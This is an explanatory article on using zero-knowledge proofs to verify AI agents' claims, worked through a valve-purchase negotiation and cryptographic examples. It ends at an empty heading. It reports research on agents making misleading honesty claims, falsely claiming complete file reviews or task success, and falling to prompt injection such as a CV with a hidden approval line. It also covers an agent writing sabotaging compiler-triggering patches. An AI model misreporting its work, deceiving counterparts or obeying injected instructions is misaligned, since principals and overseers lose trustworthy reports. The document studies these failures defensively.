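# Zero-knowledge proofs for verifying AI agents' commitments and behaviour

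## Why would an agent prove something about itself instead of showing it?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers introduced the idea in 1985, and it has recently attracted interest for use between AI agents. An agent is a program, often built on a language model, that takes actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents that buy, sell or hand over tasks regularly deal with agents that work for someone else, and each side has to decide what to believe about a program it cannot inspect.

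For example, a manufacturer's agent might be negotiating to buy 10,000 valves from a supplier's agent, and the two are close to agreeing on €80,000. The buyer's agent is authorised to spend up to €95,000, but the manufacturer would rather keep that limit private. The agent has also promised to order the same quantity again at the same price if the first batch arrives by 1 March. Before reserving stock, the supplier wants to know whether the buyer's agent is authorised to spend €80,000, which program is making the buyer's decisions, and whether the buyer will keep its promise to reorder.

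American Express's *Trust Without Disclosure* (2026), a post on the company's engineering blog, uses nearly the same case to explain why agents might need zero-knowledge proofs. The setting is plausible, since Walmart began using an automated platform to renegotiate supplier contracts in 2022 (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between language-model agents in which the buyer held private information about demand. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but they took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the delay reduced the value available to the two sides by 21% to 34%.

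### Handing over the data or the program

The buyer could settle the supplier's doubts by sending it the approved budget, the agent's instructions and perhaps the program itself, and letting it check whatever it liked. But the supplier needs only a yes or no about €80,000, and it would also learn the figure of €95,000, which American Express expects it to use as leverage.

It is unclear how much leverage an agent gains from knowing the other side's limit. Bargaining theory predicts that the informed party can capture most of the gain from trade. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this with five language models haggling over cheap household goods, and found that the informed agent did worse. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, the buyer's agent took about 53% of the gain when neither agent knew the other's limit, and about 70% when the seller's agent knew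 the buyer's limit. The other four models showed the same pattern. This looks like poor play, because the informed agents drifted towards the ambitious offers of the uninformed ones. Training the agents on profit made them stronger bargainers, so a firm would be unwise to publish its limits on the assumption that its opponents will stay bad at using them.

Other drawbacks of disclosure do not depend on bargaining skill. Business records often contain personal data, and European data protection law requires organisations to limit such data to what is necessary for their purpose. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, points out that an agent shares too much if it sends a salary or a diagnosis to another agent that needs only a yes-or-no answer, even if the exchange is carefully logged.

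Handing over the program can be worse, since an agent's instructions may state the secret in plain words. In one test item from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a benchmark of agents' loyalty to their principals, an agent must sell a used Honda with an asking price of $15,000 and a floor of $12,000, without mentioning the floor. A buyer who obtained those instructions would know the floor before the first message. The underlying model may also be a trade secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the same conflict in regulation, where the law increasingly demands openness and companies want to protect their models and data.

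A copy of the program also helps anyone who wants to attack it. The best-known weakness of language-model agents is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. He therefore thinks developers may never fully remove the problem.

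The weakness matters in bargaining. Vaccaro and colleagues held a negotiation contest in which every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model by now well out of date, and the agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its counterparts reveal their positions. David C advises operators to log failed attempts, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Someone with a private copy of the agent can do the refining where nobody is watching. (Keeping a program hidden may also protect its owner against threats, which is a separate argument for secrecy.)

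### Taking the agent's word for it

The other common approach is to ask the agent and believe its reply. According to Gopalakrishna, agents currently either send each other raw data or accept a plain-language assurance that everything is in order. An assurance such as "I am authorised to spend €80,000" reveals very little, but it is also very weak evidence.

One reason is that an agent's assurance may be a lie. In the haggling experiments, Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a language model rate the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies and 2 meant withholding information without misleading anyone. All five models averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, which corresponds to claims that are technically true but misleading. One seller's agent, whose minimum price for a bag of rice was $1.29, offered it at $1.95 and claimed this was a fair price, 1% above cost. Training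 the agents on profit improved their deals but made them less honest.

Agents also misreport when they have no evident reason to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, without any pressure or instruction to conceal anything. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The test was lenient, because reading a single distinctive line counted as covering a file.

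*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) documents a related fault called false success, in which an agent announces that it has finished but the state of the system it was working on shows that it has not. On AppWorld, a collection of tasks involving personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of the failures among agents that explicitly signalled completion. Asking a second model to check is not reliable, because the judges tended to treat longer and more complicated sequences of actions as a sign that the work was done.

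These studies examined agents reporting to their own users on files and apps, so their percentages do not apply to a claim about spending authority in a negotiation, where the agent may only have to read one number correctly. But they do show that a confident report is poor evidence of what an agent did, even with recent models.

Prompt injection is another way an assurance can go wrong, because it lets an outsider control what the agent says. Suppose someone sends the buyer a message falsely claiming that the finance department has doubled the valve budget. The buyer's agent may then give the supplier a false assurance that neither the agent's principal nor its developer intended. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 2025-generation models. Some attacks succeeded against every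 model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. In most test scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. Contestants could see more of the agent's situation than attackers normally would, so the researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks of this kind, although a real attacker can try more than once.

Checking the agent's identity does not help much with any of this, because a correctly identified agent can still be wrong about its budget. A credential can establish whom the agent works for, but even that is often unreliable in practice. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) cites a survey in which 46% of more than 1,600 technical leaders said they still authenticate agents with shared keys, which anyone who steals them can use.

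In each of these experiments, the researchers could recognise a false report because they had the transcript, the database or the true price limits. The supplier has no such record. It could ask the buyer for its records, but that would again require disclosure. The supplier needs a way to check the buyer's claim against records that stay with the buyer.

### Proofs and sealed envelopes

In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover makes a claim and supplies the proof, and the verifier checks it. The statement is the public claim, and the witness is the secret information that makes it true. In alinush's Sudoku example from *(Defining) zero-knowledge proofs*, the puzzle is public, the solution is the prover's witness, and the proof convinces the verifier that the prover knows a solution without revealing any of it. In the valve negotiation, the buyer's agent is the prover and the supplier's agent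 is the verifier. The statement is that the buyer's limit is at least €80,000, and the witness includes the actual limit of €95,000.

That statement doesn't tie "the buyer's limit" to a particular number, so the buyer's agent could pick any large number and prove something true but useless about it. A cryptographic commitment, a short string of data that fixes a secret value, partly solves this problem. Balan and colleagues give the two properties it needs. It must be hiding, so that the string reveals nothing about the value, and binding, so that nobody can later open it to a different value. For example, the buyer's finance department might commit to the limit on Monday. On Thursday, the agent could prove that the committed number is at least €80,000 without revealing it.

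Three properties make such a proof worth having:

- Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement will convince an honest verifier.
- Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement past the verifier.
- Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the exchange except that the statement is true.

Unlike an assurance, a proof has soundness, which does not depend on the prover's honesty or competence. Gopalakrishna stresses that soundness holds even when an attacker has completely taken over the prover. A prompt injection can make the buyer's agent write that its limit is €200,000, but it cannot make the agent produce a valid proof that the number in Monday's envelope is that high. The supplier's side checks the proof with a fixed calculation, so it does not have to rely on a language model's judgement either.

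This proof has two limitations. First, it concerns the value in the envelope, and Gopalakrishna states explicitly that it does not connect that value to the company's actual records. If the finance department sealed the wrong number, or the agent did the sealing itself, the proof will still be valid but the supplier will be misled. Second, zero knowledge hides the witness but not the statement being proved, so the supplier learns that the limit is at least €80,000. If the supplier then asks for proofs at €85,000, €90,000 and €95,000, an agent that answers every request will gradually reveal its limit.

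### Three kinds of statement

The supplier's three doubts call for statements of quite different kinds.

Whether the buyer may spend €80,000 is a question about the data behind an action. The proof shows that the witness, a hidden number or record, satisfies a short condition. Cryptographers often call this condition a predicate, so the proof is known as a predicate proof. Gopalakrishna has built a working system that lets a trading agent show that a client's order is within a cap without revealing the order's size. Biometric Update describes a proposal by the identity company Indicio that would also cover the seller's side, letting the supplier enforce a minimum price without disclosing it.

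To prove which program decided on an offer, the buyer would publish a cryptographic commitment to its model and, once it has computed the offer, prove that the offer was that model's output on the conversation so far. Balan and colleagues discuss these inference proofs mainly for customers who reach a model over a network and cannot tell whether the provider has quietly substituted a cheaper one. The supplier is in a similar position, since it may have dealt with the buyer's program before and want the same one again. With an inference proof, the supplier could verify that this program produced the offer, but not that the program is competent or fair.

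The promise about the second order needs a statement about what a program would do, such as that the buyer's program places the second order whenever the first batch arrives by 1 March. No single past run can establish this, because the claim covers every situation in which the batch arrives on time, including ones that have not occurred. The closest item in Balan and colleagues' survey of methods is a proof that a model reached a certain score on a benchmark, which still covers only a finite list of cases. The general claim may be quite manageable to prove for a ten-line reorder rule, but it is much harder for a language model that reads free text.

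### A proof is not a promise

If the buyer did prove the general claim about its program, the supplier might say that the buyer is now committed, but that word would have two meanings. A cryptographic commitment fixes a piece of information. Game theorists also use "commitment" for a binding promise about future action, one that the party cannot break or would lose too much by breaking. A clearer name for this second kind is strategic commitment.

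Strategic and cryptographic commitments can exist without each other. An ordinary contract with a penalty clause is a strategic commitment that involves no cryptography. Conversely, the buyer could make a cryptographic commitment to its reorder rule, prove that the rule places the second order whenever the first batch is on time, and then run a different program in March. The commitment and the proof would both still be valid, but they apply only to the committed program, which the buyer didn't run.

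Enforcement therefore has to come from outside the proof. Gopalakrishna points out, for a simpler case, that a proof system constrains nothing if an agent can reach a protected action without supplying a proof, so the surrounding software must refuse every request that arrives without a valid one. That works when the verifier controls the action, as the supplier does when it decides whether to ship. The second order is harder to enforce because the buyer decides whether to place it. The supplier would need a contract that a court will uphold, a deposit that it keeps if the order never comes, or a technical arrangement under which only the sealed program can act for the buyer. If the manufacturer's staff can still cancel by telephone, the supplier may be left without a buyer for 10,000 valves even though the proof was valid.

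## How can a proof convince someone and reveal nothing else?

The supplier in the valve negotiation wants a proof that nobody can fake, and the buyer wants one that reveals nothing except the claim. A protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 meets both requirements. It lets you convince someone that you know a secret without showing it to them, and it is simple enough to work through by hand with small numbers.

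### Schnorr's protocol

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. The powers of 2 then repeat in a cycle of eleven values (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6 and 12). The base g = 2 therefore has order 11, which means that adding 11 to an exponent does not change the result. The prover's secret is the exponent x = 7, and its public value is y = 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. In practice, x might be an agent's private key and y the public key that its principal has registered.

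Anyone can find the 7 here by counting along the list. Real systems use groups with around 2²⁵⁶ elements. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the exponent in a group that large in a feasible time, although a large quantum computer could.

To show that it knows x, the prover goes through a short exchange with the verifier:

1. The prover picks a random number w from 0 to 10, here 5, and keeps it secret. It sends t = gʷ, and since 2⁵ = 32, this first message is 9.
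2. The verifier picks a random challenge c from 0 to 10, here 3, and sends it.
3. The prover sends the response s, which is the remainder of w + cx after division by 11. Here 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, so the response is 4.
4. The verifier checks that gˢ and t × yᶜ leave the same remainder after division by 23. On the left, 2⁴ = 16. On the right, 13³ leaves 12, and 9 × 12 = 108 leaves 16.

An honest prover always passes, because g raised to the power w + cx equals gʷ times the c-th power of gˣ. The response mixes x with the random w, and the verifier could recover w from the first message only by solving the same hard problem that protects x.

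### Why a cheat fails

If the prover were reset to the moment after it sent 9 and given the challenge 5 instead of 3, it would compute 5 + 5 × 7 = 40 and respond with 7, which also passes the check. The two responses differ by 3 and the two challenges by 2, so 2x must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. The only value from 0 to 10 that fits is x = 7, so anyone who holds both responses can calculate the secret.

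A prover that could answer two challenges to the same first message could therefore work out x. A prover that doesn't know x can prepare an answer to at most one of the eleven challenges, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of passing. With 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, that chance is negligible.

Cryptographers call this argument "extraction", and they call a protocol that allows it a "proof of knowledge". The supplier wants to establish that this particular agent knows the exponent. Proving only that 13 is a power of 2 would not establish this, because that statement is true whoever makes it.

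### Why the verifier learns nothing

Someone who has never seen the secret can produce a perfect record of the same conversation by working backwards. They choose the challenge and the response first, say c = 6 and s = 2. The check requires t × 13⁶ to equal 2² = 4. Since 13⁶ leaves 6, the first message t must be 16, because 16 × 6 = 96 leaves 4. The record "16, 6, 2" passes the check, and an honest prover that picked w = 4 and received the challenge 6 would have produced the same numbers.

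There are 121 possible records that pass. An honest conversation with a verifier that picks its challenge at random is equally likely to produce any of them, and so is the forging procedure, which cryptographers call a simulator. The verifier can therefore learn nothing from a real conversation that it couldn't work out from records it forged itself, so the conversation reveals nothing about x.

The argument that the prover's answers contain the secret is compatible with the argument that the conversation does not, because each relies on a power that nobody has in a real exchange. Extraction needs two responses to the same first message, and the verifier gets only one. The simulator chooses the challenge before the first message, whereas a real prover must send its first message before it hears the challenge. A cheating prover can still guess that the challenge will be 6 and send 16 as its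 first message, but it has only a 1-in-11 chance of being right.

A careless prover can let the verifier extract its secret. Orrù and Yun (2026), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, a draft specification for the Internet Research Task Force, warn that two Schnorr proofs that reuse the same random w reveal the secret. If an operator restores an agent from a saved copy and its random-number generator restarts from the same state, the agent could make this mistake even with no attacker involved.

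### The formal definitions

Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge also have exact definitions, which apply to any statement whose witness a computer can check quickly. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) gives them for a protocol in which agents buy documents from one another. P is the honest prover, V is the honest verifier, u is the statement and z is the witness. The security parameter λ sets the size of the numbers in use, and negl(λ) is a probability that shrinks faster than 1/λᵏ for every fixed k.

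- Completeness: if z is a valid witness for u, then V accepts P's proof with probability at least 1 − negl(λ).
- Soundness: if u has no valid witness, then V accepts with probability at most negl(λ), whatever cheating prover takes the place of P.
- Zero knowledge: for every efficient verifier V*, honest or not, there is an efficient simulator that receives u but not z, and no efficient test can tell its output from what V* sees in a real run.

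Strictly speaking, a proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. A system that is sound only against provers with realistic computing power is called an argument, and most systems in practical use are arguments.

The simulation above doesn't fully meet the definition of zero knowledge, which also covers dishonest verifiers. A dishonest verifier might choose its challenge based on the first message. The simulator can then only guess the challenge and start again when it guesses wrong, which works with eleven possible challenges but not with 2¹²⁸. When the number of challenges is large, the simple argument therefore covers only verifiers that choose at random. Researchers are still adjusting the definition. Scientific American describes a 2025 result by Ilango, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study, who found that in some cases it is enough to show that nobody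 can rule out a simulator's existence.

### Removing the conversation

Schnorr's protocol requires both agents to be online, and the supplier can't use a record of the exchange to convince anyone else. If an auditor later asked why the supplier had trusted the buyer, the supplier could show the numbers 9, 3 and 4, but it could have made them up.

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a remedy in 1986. It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string that looks random. The prover computes its first message, hashes it together with the statement, and uses the result as the challenge. It then computes its response and sends everything at once. The verifier recomputes the hash and checks the response as usual. The prover still cannot know the challenge before fixing its first message, and a dishonest verifier cannot manipulate the challenge because no verifier chooses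 it. Orrù and Yun state that this method makes a protocol fully zero-knowledge if it was already zero-knowledge against honest verifiers.

However, the prover can now hide failed attempts, which a live verifier would have noticed. With only eleven possible challenges, a cheating prover could try different first messages until the hash produced the challenge it had prepared for, which would take about eleven attempts. Non-interactive proofs therefore need so many possible challenges that this search is impractical.

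Developers also have to be careful about what goes into the hash. Suppose an agent wants to prove that two public values hide the same secret exponent, one with base 2 and the other with base 3. It sends a first message for each base and a single response, and the verifier makes Schnorr's check twice. Now suppose the developer hashes only the two first messages and leaves out the public values. A cheat can choose the first messages 9 and 4 and the response 4, and see what challenge the hash gives, say 3. Only then does it work out which public values would make the checks balance, and the answer is 13 and 12:

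- For base 2, both 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave 16.
- For base 3, both 3⁴ and 4 × 12³ leave 12.

Both checks pass, but 13 is 2⁷ and 12 is 3⁴, so the exponents differ and the agent has proved something false. If the hash covers the public values, changing them changes the challenge and the trick fails. Orrù and Yun, who give the general form of this example, say that leaving public values out of the hash has caused a number of critical vulnerabilities.

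The hash must also cover the context. Orrù and Yun require the hashed context to identify the application, so that nobody can present a proof made for one system to another. They leave protection against reuse within a single application optional, so the developer of the buyer's agent would have to include the order number or the date to stop someone from presenting last month's proof of budget again. The fields must also stay distinct when a program joins them. If it simply runs them into one string, "SV1" followed by "22" becomes identical to "SV12" followed by "2".

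David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that this method is secure if the hash behaves like a perfectly random function, an assumption known as the random oracle model. This leaves a gap, because real hash functions are short public programs that anyone can study and run inside another program.

### From one secret number to any computation

Schnorr's protocol proves statements about exponents, and cryptographers have built similar three-message protocols, called sigma protocols, for related statements. The companion draft *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) covers cryptographic commitments and range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies between two limits. But a claim about which program made an offer isn't a statement of this kind.

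The theory behind such claims is older than Schnorr's protocol. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined zero knowledge in 1985 and gave protocols for particular problems in number theory. A year later, Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that every statement with a quickly checkable witness has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption is possible.

Their method uses a puzzle in which the prover must colour the points of a network with three colours, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random and makes a cryptographic commitment to the colour of every point. The verifier picks one line, and the prover opens the commitments at its two ends. The verifier sees two different colours, but the shuffling hides which colours those points had in the original solution. If the network has 100 lines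 and the prover has no valid colouring, the verifier has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching the prover in each round. The prover's chance of passing 1,000 rounds is therefore at most about 1 in 23,000. The method also works for other statements because a computer can translate them into colouring puzzles.

The translation makes this method far too slow for ordinary programs. Modern systems turn the computation into arithmetic instead. Consider the claim "I know a number x for which x³ + x + 5 = 35", where the hidden number is 3. A circuit breaks it into small steps:

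- x × x = a
- a × x = b
- b + x + 5 = 35

The witness is the list of hidden values x = 3, a = 9 and b = 27, and the prover shows that it knows values satisfying all three equations. Anyone can solve this equation, but the same technique works for a hash function or a purchasing rule with thousands of steps. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) explains that anything that isn't already addition or multiplication must be rewritten first. A condition such as "at least €80,000" needs rewriting because remainders wrap around and have no natural order. Developers usually break the number into binary digits and add equations for each digit.

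### Making the proof short

A realistic program may produce millions of equations, and checking them one by one would save the supplier little work compared with running the program. A SNARK (a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) avoids this. Yao and colleagues describe proofs that the verifier can check much faster than it could run the computation. The length of these proofs is constant or grows about as fast as a power of the logarithm of the witness's length.

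Most SNARKs achieve this by encoding the equations as a claim about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million points. If a point is chosen at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, the chance that they agree there is at most about 1 in 2¹⁰⁸. The prover commits cryptographically to its polynomials, the Fiat–Shamir hash then determines the point, and the verifier checks a few values there. Sum-check protocols and lookup arguments are ways of organising this for large computations. The prover typically has to do far more work than running the program would take.

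In the document market that Yao and colleagues propose, the seller sends the buyer an encrypted document and a SNARK. This proof shows that the seller knows a key that decrypts the document to a text whose hash matches the one the buyer already has. The buyer can check this before paying, without reading the text.

A short proof does not necessarily hide the private data used to produce it. Kolozyan and colleagues note that people call systems "zero-knowledge" when their proofs are only succinct. A buyer that relies on a SNARK to hide its budget should check that the system is zero-knowledge as well as succinct.

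Many of the most compact SNARKs require a trusted setup. Before anyone can prove anything, someone has to generate public parameters from secret random numbers and then destroy those numbers. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs that pass every check. Projects usually share the job among many people, so that forgery is impossible if at least one of them was honest. The valve supplier should therefore refuse a proof whose parameters the buyer generated alone. Transparent systems avoid the secret by using only public randomness, but their proofs are often tens or hundreds of kilobytes, compared with a few hundred bytes.

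Checking a SNARK is a short computation, so a prover can write the check as a circuit and prove that it carried out the check. This technique, called recursion, lets a prover divide a long computation into pieces, prove each piece separately, and combine the proofs into one short proof. The combining circuit has to recompute the Fiat–Shamir hash, and cryptographers have designed hash functions such as Poseidon2 that need few arithmetic operations in a circuit.

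### Proving ordinary programs

Writing circuits by hand is slow and requires expertise. A zkVM (zero-knowledge virtual machine) instead uses a single circuit that describes a simple processor, which can run any program compiled for it. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) describes how this works. The developer writes the program in an ordinary language, almost always Rust, and compiles it. The zkVM runs the compiled program and records every instruction and memory access, and the prover turns this record into a proof. The verifier checks the proof against the public inputs and outputs and an identifier of the compiled program, without rerunning the program.

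The processor circuit has separate parts for addition, memory and so on, and the proof must also show that the parts describe the same run. For instance, a value read from memory has to match the last value written there. Computationally heavy operations such as hashing often get their own circuits.

Tan and colleagues recount how Google used a proof made with SP1, a popular zkVM, to support its claims about the quantum computing resources needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography without publishing its improved designs. An agent that wanted to keep its methods secret might use a zkVM in the same way.

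### Valid proofs of false statements

Soundness is a property of a mathematical design, so it doesn't rule out mistakes in the circuit, the compiler or the software that checks the proof. Suppose that, in the cubic equation example, the developer forgets only the second equation, a × x = b. A prover can then claim that x = 10 by setting a to 100 and b to 20, since 20 + 10 + 5 = 35. Every remaining equation holds and the proof is valid, although 10³ + 10 + 5 is 1,015. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) gives a similar example from a processor circuit, where the equations for an addition let the prover choose among several results.

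Automated tools miss many such errors. Kolozyan and colleagues tried six of them on 70 real vulnerabilities in circuits written in Circom, a common circuit language. At least one tool found the bug in 32 cases when the researchers isolated the faulty code, but in only 11 of the 56 full projects that still compiled. The tools caught every isolated case where the developer assigned a value without constraining it, but none of the errors in a circuit's overall design.

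With a zkVM, application developers don't have to write constraints, but an error in the shared processor circuit can affect every program that runs on it. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zkVMs by introducing faults into their runs, which imitates a malicious or faulty prover. It found eleven bugs in three of the systems, including bugs that caused false statements to be accepted and bugs that caused true ones to be rejected.

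Tan and colleagues report that the payment protocol Payy lost about $1.9 million in September 2026 after a forged withdrawal. Payy's own circuit was correct, but the proof system underneath it had a bug.

The compiler is another weak point, because a zkVM proof covers the compiled program and not the source code that people review. Tan and colleagues collected 88 known bugs that make a compiler produce wrong code, and 48 of them led to a wrong output on SP1. These bugs seem to cause accidental harm only rarely. When the researchers built 13 existing programs with faulty and corrected compilers, the two compiled versions were byte-for-byte identical in 447 of 552 combinations. In the rest, the two versions had the same code or gave the same output on every input they tried.

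Causing harm deliberately was much easier. For about $40 per project, a language-model agent wrote patches that looked like ordinary optimisations and preserved the meaning of the source code, but triggered a known compiler bug. It succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, with 12 patches in all. Eight made the program fail on a valid input, and four produced a wrong output that the zkVM would have proved just as it would the right one. One of those four made a photo editor present an unchanged picture as the darkened version, though someone reviewing the source code would have found nothing wrong.

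### The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir

These cases all involved software mistakes. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a proof system can accept a false statement even when its developers have followed the design correctly. Their attack targets the non-interactive form of GKR, a protocol for checking large computations. As Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains, the attacker writes a program that computes the Fiat–Shamir hash itself, so it can predict the challenges and arrange its internal steps to pass them. The attacker can hide this inside a program that gives correct answers when run normally. Replacing the hash function doesn't help, because the researchers can construct such a program for any hash function.

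Cryptographers disagree about how dangerous this is. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University told Quanta that he worries more about ordinary implementation bugs in the near term, since people are unlikely to choose a program with the malicious part when a more efficient one is available. In Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier also doubts that the result will lead to practical attacks. Ran Canetti of Boston University thinks the problem is probably serious, because complex code is hard to audit and an attacker might slip the malicious part in unnoticed. The compiler experiments partly support his view, since they show how cheaply an attacker can now produce innocent-looking patches. Thaler's argument may also apply less to agents, because the prover might write the program itself and hide it from the verifier.

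The repairs proposed so far try to make the hash harder to compute than the program under test, so that the program cannot predict its own challenges. Polyhedra, which sells a proof system of the affected type, quickly released a patch along lines the three researchers had suggested. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, call it highly impractical to forbid programs complex enough to compute the hash, because hash functions are deliberately simple and the programs people want to prove are large. Such a ban would also interfere with recursion, which relies on computing the hash inside a circuit.

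Arnon and Yogev instead propose making the prover solve a puzzle before it can obtain a challenge. Solving the puzzle takes longer than running the program would, and the prover includes the solution in the proof. The verifier can check the solution quickly, but a malicious program would have to solve the puzzle within its own run, and it is too small to do so. They prove that this works in an idealised model in which the program can consult the same random function as everyone else. In the February 2025 version, they prove it for three-message protocols and leave longer ones for future work. An attacker might also exploit weaknesses in a real hash function that the model doesn't represent.

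*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) gives a partly machine-checked security proof for one use of GKR, but only for the interactive version, in which the verifier picks its own random challenges. Two agents that are online together could use that version and avoid Fiat–Shamir, but the supplier would then have nothing that could convince its auditor.

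## Can an agent prove that an action keeps to a rule without showing the data?

The valve buyer gives a predicate proof when it shows that its hidden limit is at least €80,000. The most complete working example of such a proof between agents is Proof Gateway, a trading system that Gopalakrishna published in August 2026. In this system, a trading agent prepares a $7.35 million order for a retail client. Before the order can go to market, a risk agent must confirm, without seeing the amount, that it does not exceed a cap of $10 million.

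The check has the same form as proving that someone is over 18 without showing their date of birth. The EU's 2024 regulation on digital identity wallets names zero-knowledge proofs as a technology for that purpose.

### Committing to the amount

The trading agent's side first makes a Pedersen commitment to the amount, a method Torben Pedersen presented in 1991. In the notation of Schnorr's protocol, a commitment to the value v is C = gᵛ × hʳ. The bases g and h are public, and r is a random number that the prover keeps secret. The scheme requires that nobody know which power of g equals h.

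The small group from Schnorr's protocol, which uses remainders after division by 23, illustrates this with g = 2 and h = 3. A prover that commits to v = 1 with r = 2 publishes 2 × 9 = 18. Someone who sees 18 cannot tell which value it contains, because v = 3 with r = 10 also gives 18 (2³ × 3¹⁰ leaves 18 after division by 23). Every possible v has exactly one r that produces 18, so the commitment hides the value even from someone with unlimited computing power.

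Binding depends on the difficulty of finding an exponent. A prover that knew both ways of producing 18 could use them to calculate that 3 is 2⁸. Finding that exponent is easy in this group but infeasible in the groups used in practice, so a prover there cannot change its value later.

Pedersen commitments also allow arithmetic on hidden numbers. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. Anyone can also divide g^cap by C to get a commitment to cap − v without knowing v. If the cap in the small example is 2, the verifier divides 2² = 4 by 18 and gets 13, because 13 × 18 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. This is a commitment to 1, the difference between the cap and the hidden value. The verifier does this calculation itself, so the prover cannot substitute a different number.

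### Why two range proofs are enough

Each of the Proof Gateway's range proofs shows that a number lies between 0 and a fixed upper limit. The gateway counts in cents and uses 32-bit numbers, so the limit is about 4.29 billion cents, or $42.9 million. The prover gives one range proof for v and another for cap − v. If neither number is negative, v must lie between 0 and the cap.

For the $7.35 million order, v is 735 million cents and the difference is 265 million, so both proofs succeed. For a $12.5 million order, the difference is −250 million. Exponents wrap around at the size of the group, which is around 2²⁵², so −250 million counts as a number just below that size. This is far outside the range, so no valid proof exists.

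The range proof for v itself is also necessary. Suppose the permitted range is 0 to 3 and the cap is 2 in the small group, where exponents run from 0 to 10. A prover that commits to 3 fails, because 2 − 3 wraps around to 10. But if the prover commits to 10 (the same as −1), the difference 2 − 10 wraps around to 3, which is within the range, so only the range proof for v rules out this commitment.

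Gopalakrishna implemented range proofs in two ways. The simpler version commits to each binary digit separately and proves that each one is 0 or 1. A commitment C equals hʳ if the digit is 0 and g × hʳ if it is 1. The prover therefore has to show that it knows an r for which either C or C ÷ g equals hʳ, without revealing which.

The prover does so with two Schnorr proofs. It carries out the true one normally and forges the other by working backwards, as the simulator did. The Fiat–Shamir hash fixes only the sum of the two challenges, so the prover can choose one challenge in advance but not both. Both proofs pass, and the verifier cannot tell which one is forged. The verifier can also combine the digit commitments into a commitment to the whole number.

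The practical version uses Bulletproofs, a range-proof system from 2018 that needs no trusted setup. Proof size grows with the logarithm of the number of digits. A range proof for 32 digits takes 608 bytes, compared with 28.3 kilobytes for the digit-by-digit version.

### From a proof to a permitted order

The gateway is an ordinary program, with no language model inside, that stands between the agents and the action they want to take. An order passes through it as follows:

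1. A governance team writes the rule, gives it a name and version number, and signs it. The gateway checks the signature when the team publishes the rule and again each time it reads it.
2. For each request, the gateway issues a fresh random number, known as a nonce, together with the rule version, the identities of the two agents and the reference of the order.
3. A prover located with the data fetches the amount, commits to it and makes the proof. All the details from the previous step go into the Fiat–Shamir hash.
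4. The gateway checks the proof, adds an entry to its audit log and returns a decision.

The rules must be signed because an agent that could write its own rule would choose a generous cap and comply with it. The same problem arises when the rule is secret. A draft standard from Ethereum Improvement Proposals hides the policy and leaves the action public, the reverse of the Proof Gateway's arrangement. Its discussion post, *[Draft/Idea] Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts*, acknowledges that a secret policy permitting everything would still produce valid proofs. So someone the verifier trusts must be responsible for the rule.

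Because of the nonce and the order reference, a proof works only for the request that prompted it. A new version of the rule also makes proofs under the old version useless.

The gateway refuses any governed action that arrives without a valid proof. Its audit log records the commitment, a hash of the proof, the rule and the decision, but not the amount. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so anyone who later edits an entry breaks the chain of hashes. An auditor who has kept the proof can check it again years later without seeing the client's data.

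Agents commonly use the Model Context Protocol to call tools and Agent2Agent to talk to each other, but neither protocol has a place for such proofs. Gopalakrishna designed an attachment that fits both and ran the same trading check over each. The attachment is a proposal, so two companies would both have to adopt it before their agents could exchange proofs this way.

### How fast it is, and what the tests cover

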